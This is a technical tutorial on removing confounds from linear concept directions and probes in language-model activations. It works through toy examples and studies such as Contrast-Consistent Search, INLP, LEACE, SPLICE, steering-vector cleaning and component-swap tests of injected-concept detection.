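The Fisher discriminant beats the metadata classifier by 16 to 20 points, so the activations contain something that the recorded metadata do not. This gap doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the concept, because the probe may use the metadata too, and because the metadata classifier uses only the properties that were recorded. The Qwen figure is also weaker evidence because it comes from the last token of the model's response, when the text already shows which instruction the model followed. A stricter test would score the probe separately within each conflict.

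The probes also transferred poorly between categories of conflict. On Qwen, probes averaged 0.50 balanced accuracy, which is chance, when tested on a different category from the one they were trained on, compared with 0.68 within a category. On gpt-oss-20b the averages were 0.56 and 0.65. This casts doubt on the assumption that the concept adds the same vector c in every cluster. If the effects differ, weighting the clusters equally recovers their average, which may not be close to the effect in any cluster. For example, if two effects have equal length, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each when they are at right angles, and is zero when they are opposite.

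An average over clusters can still be useful for steering. The study fitted a separate logistic-regression direction to each of four conflicts in Llama, then averaged the directions with equal weight. At a steering strength of 5, the average raised the share of coherent responses that obeyed the system from 0.132 to 0.395, while the separate directions reached 0.11 to 0.26. At a strength of 7, the average reached 0.530. A direction fitted to all four conflicts at once steered less well, although it was nearly parallel to the average. The study attributes this to the conflicts with the largest activation shifts dominating the pooled fit. Even with the average, two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction did not improve.

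### Clusters that reverse a correlation

Clusters can also distort studies that compare vectors without training a classifier. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which two-step questions a language model would get wrong. For example, "When was the writer of *1984* born?" requires finding the writer and then the birth year. The researchers expected more errors when the activations for the two steps had high cosine similarity, because the steps would then interfere with each other.

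The raw activations clustered by task and prompt type, so the cosines mostly reflected which clusters the two steps came from. Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean of its cluster from each activation:

h′(x) = h(x) − (mean activation of the cluster containing x)

In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and correct answers was +0.178 before centring and −0.210 after it. When interference was used to rank the model's failures, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.778 with raw cosines and 0.873 with centred ones. A random ranking would score 0.784, the share of questions that the model got wrong.

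The reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Within each pair of clusters, higher interference already went with more errors before centring. But the pairs differed in both their typical cosines and their accuracy, and pooling them hid the trend. This makes the improvement more credible than the one in Robbani's survey data, which appeared only when the groups were pooled. However, Lu and colleagues identified the clusters by looking at plots, so another researcher might draw them differently and get a different correlation.

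### Contrast-Consistent Search and its distractors

Searches for truth directions have used separate means for separate formats since 2022. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a direction without labels. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), pairs every question with both "Yes" and "No". The two versions differ in their last word and in whether they are true, and the difference in wording would easily outweigh the difference in truth. CCS therefore subtracts the mean activation of all "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions.

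This is centring by cluster, with the answer form as the cluster. It preserves the truth component best when half the questions have the answer "Yes", because each form is then true half the time and its mean contains no truth component. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets this way and also centred each prompt template separately.

CCS then trains a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising

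[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term of the CCS loss is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%.

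Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features other than truth satisfy this objective. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes both terms zero. The proof shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that training will find it or that a linear probe can express it.

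Their experiments showed that the problem occurs in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran them through the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The unsupervised methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts contained the opinion of a fictional expert named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment.

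The added words were unrelated to sentiment, so they would bias a labelled difference-in-means only by chance. CCS has no labels and tends to find whatever feature varies most between the two answer forms. Both versions of a question end in the same added word, but Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that its effect doesn't cancel when the versions are compared because the model also represents combinations of features, here the added word together with the answer form. Suppose the gap between the two forms is g + b for "Banana" questions and g + s for "Shed" questions. Subtracting the overall means removes g + (b + s)/2, which leaves (b − s)/2 for "Banana" questions and (s − b)/2 for "Shed" questions, a strong signal unrelated to truth.

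They correct for this by centring each answer form within each cluster, which removes b and s separately. To find the clusters without labels, they average the two versions of each question and group the averages with a standard clustering algorithm. On Mistral-7B with random added words, CCS accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77. A simpler method, which applies PCA to the differences between the two forms, improved from 0.51 to 0.81. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS rose from 0.56 to 0.77, but the PCA method rose only from 0.68 to 0.69.

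The approach assumes that the average of the two versions contains no information about the right answer. That may not hold for film reviews, since both versions contain the same review. If the algorithm separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, each answer form would always be true or always be false within a cluster, and centring would delete the truth signal. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and report that it seems to hold in practice. They normalise the test set as a whole instead of using the cluster means, because a new question may belong to none of the training clusters. The method did not help when accuracy depended on how the prompt introduced the question, because there was no distracting feature to remove.

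### A grand mean pulled toward the larger group

Imbalance can also distort the reference mean when there are many concepts instead of two classes. Imagine a study of 171 emotion concepts, of which 50 are positive and 121 negative. On an axis running from unpleasant to pleasant, each positive concept sits at +1 and each negative one at −1. The grand mean is

(50 − 121)/171 = −0.415

The list's mean is −0.415 because it contains more negative words than positive ones. Subtracting this mean moves the positive concepts from +1 to +1.415 and the negative ones from −1 to −0.585. A neutral item moves from 0 to +0.415, so it appears mildly positive only because of the imbalance in the list.

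The shift also changes cosines. Suppose every vector also has a component of length 1 that no other vector shares. Before centring, the neutral item has a cosine of 0 with every emotion. Afterwards, it has a cosine of about 0.31 with each positive emotion and −0.19 with each negative one. The cosine between two positive emotions rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while the cosine between two negative emotions falls from 0.50 to 0.25. A researcher could easily conclude that negative emotions are more varied than positive ones, when the only difference is how many of each are in the set.

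Averaging the cluster means removes the shift, because the positive cluster's mean of +1 and the negative cluster's mean of −1 average to 0, which leaves the neutral item where it was. But the result depends on how the researcher draws the clusters. If the negative concepts were split into anger, fear, sadness and disgust while the positive ones stayed in a single cluster, the average of the five cluster means would be (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which is farther from zero than the grand mean. Equal weighting corrects the shift along the pleasantness axis only if the clusters balance on that axis. If zero is meant to represent "neutral", the mean of a separate set of neutral examples is a more direct reference, provided that they match the emotion examples in length and format.

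## Projecting a confound out of a direction or a representation

Comparing examples within a cluster requires clusters that contain both classes, and some datasets have none. If every positive example in the toy data had the topic t = +1 and every negative one had t = −1, the difference-in-means would be 2 e1 + 4 e2, and no reweighting could separate its two parts. But a researcher can still learn how activations change with topic from other text, which need not involve the concept. If that text gives the topic direction 4 e2, projecting it out of the concept vector leaves 2 e1.

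Projecting out topic works only if topic changes the activations in the same way in both sets of text. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to remove.

### The projection formula

To remove a direction u of length 1 from a vector v, subtract the component of v along u:

v′ = v − (u·v)u

This is the ablation formula, applied to the concept vector instead of an activation. To remove several directions at once, make them the columns of a matrix U and compute

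v′ = (I − UUᵀ)v

where I is the identity matrix. The product Uᵀv lists the components of v along the columns, and multiplying by U turns that list back into a vector.

The columns must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Suppose we want to remove both e1 and (e1 + e2)/√2 from e2. Removing e1 changes nothing, and then removing (e1 + e2)/√2 leaves (e2 − e1)/2, which has a component along e1. The correct result is zero, because e2 lies in the plane spanned by the two directions. Removing e1 and e2 instead, which span the same plane and are at right angles, gives zero.

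For reading a concept, it makes no difference whether we project the vector or the activations. The matrix I − UUᵀ is symmetric, so

v′·h = v·(I − UUᵀ)h

and the cleaned vector gives a raw activation the same score as the raw vector gives a cleaned activation. The difference-in-means of the cleaned activations is also v′. The choice does matter when the model or a new classifier uses the result. Projecting the activations during a run takes the direction away from all later layers, whereas steering with v′ only keeps it out of the push. A classifier trained on cleaned activations can also adjust its other weights, so it generally differs from the old classifier with u projected out.

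Projecting u out of v shortens v. If the cosine between v and u is c, the length of v′ is √(1 − c²) times the length of v. The topic-skewed steering vector of Xenos and colleagues had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 53% of its length remains after topic is projected out. When c is close to 1, little remains except estimation error, and rescaling v′ to length 1 magnifies that error.

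### Estimating the confound direction

The obvious way to get a topic direction is the difference in means between topics. In the original toy data, with its 80/20 split, this gives 1.2 e1 + 4 e2 instead of 4 e2. The e1 part appears because 80% of the examples with t = +1 are positive, compared with 20% of those with t = −1.

To project this direction out of the concept vector 2 e1 + 2.4 e2, first find how much of it to subtract:

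(2 × 1.2 + 2.4 × 4) / (1.2² + 4²) = 12/17.44 = 0.688

Then

v′ = (2 − 0.688 × 1.2) e1 + (2.4 − 0.688 × 4) e2 = 1.17 e1 − 0.35 e2

The cosine with the concept axis rises from 0.64 to 0.96, but the topic component changes sign, so a positive example with t = +1 now scores lower than a positive example with t = −1. This happens because the projection makes the average score equal for the two topics. Since most examples with t = +1 are positive, the averages can only be equal if v′ gives t a negative weight.

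With noise of variance 1 along every axis, the projection raises the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.88 on test data with balanced topics, where e1 alone would reach 0.92. On data with the same topic imbalance as the training set, the projection lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.78, so a drop on the original data does not show that the projection failed.

Projecting out the topic direction computed from balanced data, 4 e2, gives the exact answer, 2 e1. The unbalanced data gives the same topic direction if the topics are compared within just the positive examples or just the negative examples.

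He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a general formula for the mixture. In the toy data it amounts to

1.2 e1 + 4 e2 = 4 e2 + 0.6 × 2 e1

The first term on the right is the topic difference within each class. The second is the concept difference multiplied by 0.6, which is the gap between the two topics' shares of positive examples. The stronger the association between concept and confound, the more of the concept a naive confound direction contains.

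### Removing several directions

Removing a confound with K values, such as K topics, takes up to K − 1 directions, because the K cluster means sum to zero after centring. Researchers may also want to project out directions for length, format or source. Each of these directions will remove more of the concept if it is estimated from data in which the property correlates with the concept.

When the confound is unlabelled, PCA can find candidate directions to remove. Some emotion studies remove the top principal components of emotionally neutral text. In the toy setting, this works perfectly if the neutral text covers both topics equally and doesn't vary in the concept. The variance is then 5 along e2 and 1 along every other axis, so the first component is e2.

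Removing principal components works less well on the labelled toy data themselves. The first component there is 0.33 e1 + 0.94 e2, and removing it leaves a vector whose cosine with the concept axis is 0.94. Removing the second component too leaves nothing, because the first two components span the plane of concept and topic. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so a strong concept can rank high enough to be removed, and a confound with little variance can rank too low to be removed.

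Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, use PCA to remove scenario content from emotion vectors. For each scenario, they generate a neutral and an emotional response and take the difference between their activations. They subtract the emotion's average difference, find the main components of the remainders across all emotions, and project those components out. The first principal component of the result is the emotion vector.

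Taken literally, this recipe could remove the emotion in two ways. Subtracting the average removes any emotion shift that is the same in every scenario, just as it removed the concept in the repeng library. If the emotion's strength varies a lot between scenarios, the emotion could be one of the main components, which the projection removes. Yet at the highest steering strength, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's average emotion score from 69.5 to 84.2, so either some of the emotion survives both steps or the code differs from the formulas. A safer recipe would find the components in the centred differences but project them out of the average difference, which contains the emotion's constant shift.

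### Orthogonal directions can have correlated scores

Two vectors at right angles can still produce correlated scores. If S is the covariance matrix of the activations, the scores v·h and u·h have the covariance

vᵀSu

which can be far from zero when v·u = 0.

Take activations with two coordinates and S = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal. Their scores each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so the correlation is 0.5. To remove the correlation, subtract a multiple of u that depends on S:

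v′ = v − (vᵀSu / uᵀSu) u

With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the fraction is 1/2, so v′ = v − u/2 = (1, −0.5). The covariance between the score along v′ and the second coordinate is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Although v was orthogonal to u, v′ is not, and its cosine with u is −0.45.

Whether to remove a correlation depends on its source. If the two coordinates are correlated only because they share noise, (1, −0.5) is the cleaner measurement. In the toy data, with noise of variance 1, the scores along e1 and e2 have a correlation of 0.38 because positive examples mostly have the topic t = +1. The axis e1 is already the right direction, and removing the correlation would change it to e1 − 0.24 e2, which is biased against that topic. Computing S within each class avoids this bias, since concept and topic scores are uncorrelated once y is fixed.

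### Probe weights and activation patterns

A confound direction can also come from a trained classifier, but its weights do not show how the confound changes the activations. Suppose the confound moves the first coordinate by 2 and leaves the second alone, and S, as above, is the covariance within each confound group. The Fisher discriminant S⁻¹(2, 0) points along (1, −0.5). The negative weight on the second coordinate cancels some of the shared noise, which raises the AUROC for the confound from 0.84 to 0.88.

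Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues discussed this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates can't rely on a decoder's weights, because a large weight may sit on a sensor that only helps to cancel noise. What the surgeon needs is the pattern, meaning the change in the recordings that accompanies the signal. For a single weight vector w, the pattern is

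a = Sw / (wᵀSw)

where S is the covariance of the data and wᵀSw is the variance of the score. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used this conversion to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder. In the example, S(1, −0.5) is (1.5, 0) and the variance is 1.5, so the pattern is (1, 0), the coordinate that the confound really moves.

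A difference-in-means is already a pattern, but the weights of a logistic regression or Fisher discriminant are not. If a confound probe has weights w and pattern a, then for any vector v, v·a is proportional to vᵀSw, the covariance between v's score and the probe's, where S is the data covariance. A vector orthogonal to the pattern therefore has a score uncorrelated with the probe's, but orthogonality to the weights doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the weights are (1, −0.5) and the confound shifts only the first coordinate, by 2, the score of (0.5, 1) changes by 1 even though that vector is orthogonal to the weights, while the score of (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the pattern, doesn't change.

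### Iterative nullspace projection

Cleaning one vector leaves the confound in the activations, where another probe can find it. Linear erasure edits the activations so that no linear classifier can. An early method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the confound from the activations.
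2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat the projection as long as it predicts the confound better than chance.
4. Multiply the projection matrices together, so that a single matrix does the whole edit.

One round of projection is usually not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information about the confound. In the two-coordinate example, projecting out the weights (1, −0.5) shrinks the gap between the confound groups from (2, 0) to (0.4, 0.8), and a second classifier still reaches an AUROC of 0.65. Only one dimension is left, so the second round deletes everything. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) would have closed the gap in one step and left the second coordinate unchanged.

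In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues removed gender from word vectors by projecting out the difference between the two group means once, and compared the result with 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore doubted that the later rounds were removing subtler traces of gender.

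### LEACE and the zero-covariance theorem

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) proves why a single projection can be enough. Its theorem covers linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. These classifiers can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the confound label. For a confound with two values, this is equivalent to the two groups having equal mean activations.

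Equal group means are sufficient to keep a linear classifier from doing better than one that gives every example the same score. Every linear score then has the same average in both groups, and with a convex loss, replacing each example's score with that average never increases the average loss. Equal means are also necessary, because if the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the logistic loss.

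The theorem does not rule out prediction by other rules. If one group has scores of 1, 1 and −2 and the other has −1, −1 and 2, both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six scores correctly.

Many edits satisfy the zero-covariance condition, including the mean projection. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

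Here m is the mean activation, and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the confound after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula isolates the part of the centred activation that covaries with the confound and subtracts it from the original activation.

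For a confound with two values, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the group means, Σ the covariance of all the activations, and w = Σ⁻¹δ. Then

r(h) = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·δ)] δ

LEACE measures the confound with the weights of a Fisher discriminant and subtracts it along the confound's pattern, δ. The mean projection also subtracts along δ, but it uses δ for the measurement too, so its estimate of the confound includes shared noise.

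Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coordinates. The first is a random ±1, and the second is the first plus the confound label, which is also ±1. An orthogonal projection has to set the second coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts the first coordinate from the second to get the label, then subtracts the label from the second coordinate. This leaves a copy of the first coordinate, and the mean squared change is 1.

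Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, verb and so on) at every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, which makes the smaller edit, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that satisfied the same condition. A researcher who used only the orthogonal projection would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

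INLP had a similar problem in BERT, an older language model with 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common tag. The damage to BERT's predictions was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method changed where the effect appeared strongest.

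Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen an activation, and in early tests the activations at some layers grew until the model's output became invalid. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection where necessary, which still satisfies the theorem.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

The theorem covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit the edit. He et al. tested how much this matters on face images from the CelebA dataset, using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. For each pair, they used LEACE to erase one attribute from the models' activations. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees for that data. On new images, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90, so most of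 the information remained in nonlinear form.

These are image models, but language models are also nonlinear, and their later layers could in principle use the same kind of nonlinear trace. A model whose behaviour doesn't change after LEACE may therefore still be relying on the confound. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can remove nonlinear traces without damaging other information, because in the worst case the activations could hold the confound in encrypted form.

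### What linear erasure takes from the concept

LEACE has the same problem as the toy projection when the confound is correlated with the concept. If we use it to erase topic from the unbalanced toy data, with noise of variance 1, the difference-in-means for the concept changes from 2 e1 + 2.4 e2 to 1.21 e1 − 0.22 e2. Its cosine with the concept axis is 0.98, but the concept gap has shrunk by 39% and the topic tilt is again reversed.

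He and colleagues prove that no linear edit avoids this. If concept and confound are associated, a useful concept score can't have the same average for both values of the confound and also ignore the confound among examples of the same class. In the toy data, a perfect concept score averages 0.6 for one topic and −0.6 for the other because one topic has more positive examples. Erasing topic makes these averages equal, so any score that remains informative must differ between topics within a class.

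An experiment on 19,237 chest X-rays measured how much erasing a confound weakens detection of the concept. The concept was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the confound was the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one. The table shows AUROCs for detecting pneumothorax from the raw activations, from activations after LEACE erased the tube, and from activations after a variant removed only the covariance with the tube within each diagnosis. The last row shows the AUROC for detecting the tube among images with the same diagnosis.

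| | Raw | LEACE | Within-diagnosis LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe, images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

Part of the drop from 0.907 to 0.731 is desirable, since the raw probe could use the tube as a shortcut. But LEACE also made the probe worse on images without a tube, and left it worse at detecting treated cases than untreated ones, the same reversed tilt as in the toy example. The neural network lost only 0.021, so most of the information about the condition was still present, but in a form that a linear probe, and therefore a concept direction, can't use.

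The within-diagnosis variant corresponds to estimating the topic direction separately among positive and negative toy examples. It recovered about three-quarters of the performance the linear probe had lost and hid the tube within each diagnosis almost as well as LEACE. However, it needs labels for both properties and enough examples of every combination. Each fit had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction precisely in 768 dimensions. On CelebA, where most associations were weak, the variant reduced the loss only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

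When the confound is only weakly associated with the concept, ordinary LEACE removes little information about the concept. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Preserving the covariance with the concept

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition to LEACE. Its method, SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), sets the activations' covariance with the confound label to zero and leaves their covariance with a second label, here the concept's, unchanged. Among all linear edits that do both, it chooses the one that changes the activations least. Both conditions can be met only if the two covariances point in different directions, so the method can't help when the confound always matches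 the concept.

The researchers tested SPLICE on biographies, removing gender information while a classifier predicted whether the person was a professor. They varied how strongly gender and profession were associated in the training data and used test data with no association between them. The experiments retrained the final classifier with a penalty on large weights, and in this setting SPLICE did better than the earlier methods.

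Holsteg and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, linear classifiers retrained on the outputs of two projections make identical predictions if the projections remove the same directions and training has a unique solution. He and colleagues confirmed this on the chest X-rays, where the AUROCs of retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between LEACE and SPLICE. SPLICE can still have an advantage when later layers of a model take the edited activations as input, because those layers are not retrained.

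SPLICE leaves the steering vector confounded with topic, though. It preserves the contaminated covariance, so in the toy data the difference-in-means after the edit is still 2 e1 + 2.4 e2. This vector ranks the edited activations in the same order as 1.17 e1 − 0.35 e2 ranks the raw ones, because the edit has removed the component that would reveal the topic. But adding it to an unedited model's activations moves them further along topic than along the concept.

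### Removing a confound without labels for it

Xenos and colleagues propose a projection that needs labels for several concepts but none for the confound. They reason that a confound such as topic also varies among the examples of other concepts. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, therefore keeps the directions along which the target concept's examples are spread widely and the other concepts' examples are not. It starts with a scatter matrix for each concept c, which combines the spread of its examples with the distance of their mean from the average m of all the concept means:

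S_c = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over the examples of concept c

For a target concept, it then subtracts the average scatter of the others, with a weight r:

A = S_target − r × (average of the other S_c)

The k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues form the columns of a matrix U. The steering vector is UUᵀ(μ_target − m), so here U contains the directions to keep.

Suppose the toy data's positive class is the target and many other concepts are centred on the offset, with both topics equally common and noise of variance 1. Without projection, the cosine with the concept axis is 0.64. Keeping one direction raises it to 0.83 with r = 1 and to 0.99 with r = 3. The toy data's negative class couldn't be the only comparison, because its scatter matrix is identical to the positive class's.

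The earlier planted-topic experiment tests this on real activations. On the topic-skewed data, the covariance method raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543, close to the 0.583 achieved with topic labels. Its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction. The method's score was still 12% lower than with natural topic proportions.

The experiment suits the method in one respect, because Xenos and colleagues found the topic groups by clustering activations, which ensured that the planted confound was prominent. On the full benchmark, with no planted confound, the projection also raised the steering scores of ordinary difference-in-means vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 in three models. Part of the gain over other methods depends on tuning k and r separately for each concept, which added 0.14 to 0.19 over a shared default.

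Adding five to ten other concepts clearly improved the score over using a single concept-free class. The score peaked at 20 concepts and declined at 50, perhaps because a larger pool includes concepts similar to the target.

If the other concepts don't vary in the confound, the method makes the contamination worse. Suppose only the target's examples vary in topic, and all the other examples share one neutral topic. Topic is then the direction that most distinguishes the target's spread from theirs. Keeping one direction lowers the cosine with the concept axis from 0.64 to 0.33, whatever the value of r.

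## Testing what a direction still carries once the confound is removed

In the toy data we can judge a cleaned direction by its cosine with e1, because we put the concept there. With real activations nobody knows the correct direction, so we remove the confound and test whether the direction still predicts the label on new examples and whether it still changes what the model does. Researchers can remove the confound from the direction itself, from the scores it gives, or from the activations inside a running model.

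### Splitting the direction

Projecting a confound direction u out of a concept direction v splits v into a part along u and a remainder r. The test has four steps:

1. Fit v on training examples. Estimate u within each class, or from other text in which the confound and the concept are unrelated.
2. Calculate r by projecting u out of v.
3. On held-out examples, measure the AUROC of v, of u and of r for the concept label.
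4. Repeat the measurement on examples in which the confound is equally common in both classes, if such examples exist.

For the toy direction 2 e1 + 2.4 e2, with noise of variance 1 along every axis, the AUROCs are:

| Direction | Topic mix as in training | Balanced topics |
|---|---|---|
| Whole direction, 2 e1 + 2.4 e2 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Part along topic, 2.4 e2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Remainder, 2 e1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

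The remainder predicts the label on its own, so the direction contains more than topic. If the remainder had scored 0.5 while the topic part did as well as the whole, the direction would have detected only topic. The topic part's score of 0.80 shows only that topic predicts the label in these data. The fall from 0.90 to 0.68 once the topics are balanced shows that the direction depends on topic.

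A remainder with a high AUROC can still mislead, because AUROC ignores length. The remainder of 0.1 e1 + 2 e2 also scores 0.92, although the whole direction ranks examples almost entirely by topic and scores only 0.51 on balanced data. A report should therefore state how much of v's length the remainder keeps. It should also compare the remainder with random directions, since an AUROC slightly above 0.5 may be due to chance.

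Some researchers instead train a new probe on the cleaned activations. This tests whether the activations contain other information about the label. They can contain such information even if v does not capture it.

### Adjusting the scores

Many confounds are numbers attached to each example, such as the length of a response or the probability that the model assigned to it, and nobody has a direction for them. In that case the researcher can adjust the score s = v·h:

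1. Score the held-out examples with the fixed direction v.
2. On some of these examples, fit a regression that predicts s from the measured confound z.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual score on the other examples. Rotate the roles until every example has an adjusted score.
4. Measure how well the adjusted scores predict the label.

A common measure for the last step is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between score and label after a linear regression has removed z from both. It depends on three ordinary correlations:

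r(s,y | z) = [r(s,y) − r(s,z) r(y,z)] / √[(1 − r(s,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²)]

The toy direction's score has a correlation of 0.70 with the label and a partial correlation of 0.46 once we control for topic.

The AUROC falls too far, from 0.90 to 0.71, because the regression subtracts 6t from a score that is 2y + 4.8t plus noise. This leaves the same reversed topic tilt as a naive projection. Including the label in the regression and subtracting only the topic term gives the correct slope of 4.8 and an AUROC of 0.82. That is still below the remainder's 0.92, because projection also removes the noise along e2, which regression leaves in the score.

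### Swapping components in a running model

Neither test shows whether the model uses the remainder. To find out, a researcher can take two vectors a and b from groups that produce different behaviour and exchange one component between them:

- projection swap: keep a's remainder, but give it b's component along u;
- residual swap: keep a's component along u, but give it b's remainder.

If the behaviour depends only on the component along u, the projection swap makes a behave like b and the residual swap has no effect. If u is irrelevant, the results are reversed. If each swap moves the behaviour part of the way towards b's, both components matter. Swapping within a group gives a baseline for the disruption caused by combining parts of different vectors.

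*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used these swaps to study models' apparent ability to detect concepts injected into their activations. When researchers add a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought, it sometimes answers yes and names the concept. A mundane explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that makes the model agree with any question.

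The study injected vectors for 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, with 100 trials for each. Detection rates ranged from 100% for "garlic" to 0% for "silk". The model never reported an injection when there was none. The study called the 242 concepts with a detection rate of at least 32% successes and the other 258 failures. It then took the difference between the two groups' mean vectors as u and exchanged components between successes and failures. It repeated the experiment with a ridge direction, the weights of a regularised regression that predicts each concept's detection rate from its vector. The table shows the average detection rates.

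| Direction and group | No swap | Projection swap | Residual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, successes | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Mean difference, failures | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |
| Ridge, successes | 65.3% | 49.6% | 31.6% |
| Ridge, failures | 9.2% | 17.9% | 36.0% |

If detection depended only on the mean-difference direction, the projection swap would have lowered the detection rate for successes to about 8.8%. It produced 47% of that drop, and the residual swap produced 38%. Disruption alone does not explain well why detection rose among failures, because the judge counted only coherent answers as detections, though it could explain a fall.

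The ridge direction predicts detection on new concepts fairly well, explaining 44% of the variance, but swapping it covered only 28% of the distance for successes, while swapping the residual covered 60%. Regression weights don't necessarily point along the axis on which the groups differ, so the residual may still contain much of the mean difference. A large effect from the residual can therefore mean that u was a poor choice of direction.

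Another experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* doesn't depend on that choice. If the model reported an injection whenever a vector had a large enough positive component along some direction, then for two concepts A and B, at most one of A − B and B − A could trigger a report. Both triggered one in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of successful concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of failed concepts. The study also projected the mean difference out of the successful vectors and found three main axes in what was left, each of which triggered detection when used for steering.

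### A badly measured confound

A remainder can pass the prediction tests even if the probe's score reflects only the confound. Suppose the confound has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and the probe's score equals the confound exactly. Controlling for the confound itself would leave no correlation between the score and the label. But the researcher has only a noisy measurement of the confound, with a reliability of 0.8, so 80% of the measurement's variance comes from the true confound and 20% from error.

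The measurement has a correlation of √0.8, or 0.894, with the score and 0.6 × 0.894, or 0.537, with the label. The partial correlation is then

(0.6 − 0.894 × 0.537) / √[(1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.288)] = 0.12 / 0.377 = 0.32

which looks like clear evidence for the concept. In general, if the confound's correlation with the label is ρ and the reliability is λ, a probe that reads only the confound has a partial correlation of

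ρ √(1 − λ) / √(1 − λρ²)

With ρ = 0.6, that gives 0.23 at a reliability of 0.9 and still 0.07 at 0.99.

With more data, this mistake looks more statistically significant. With 200 examples, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.07, so 0.32 is more than four standard errors from zero. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, analysed this problem in psychology, where researchers often claim that a new test predicts something beyond what an old one does. They found that false positives were most common with large samples and moderate reliability, and that the rate approached 100% in some cases. They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error together with the effect.

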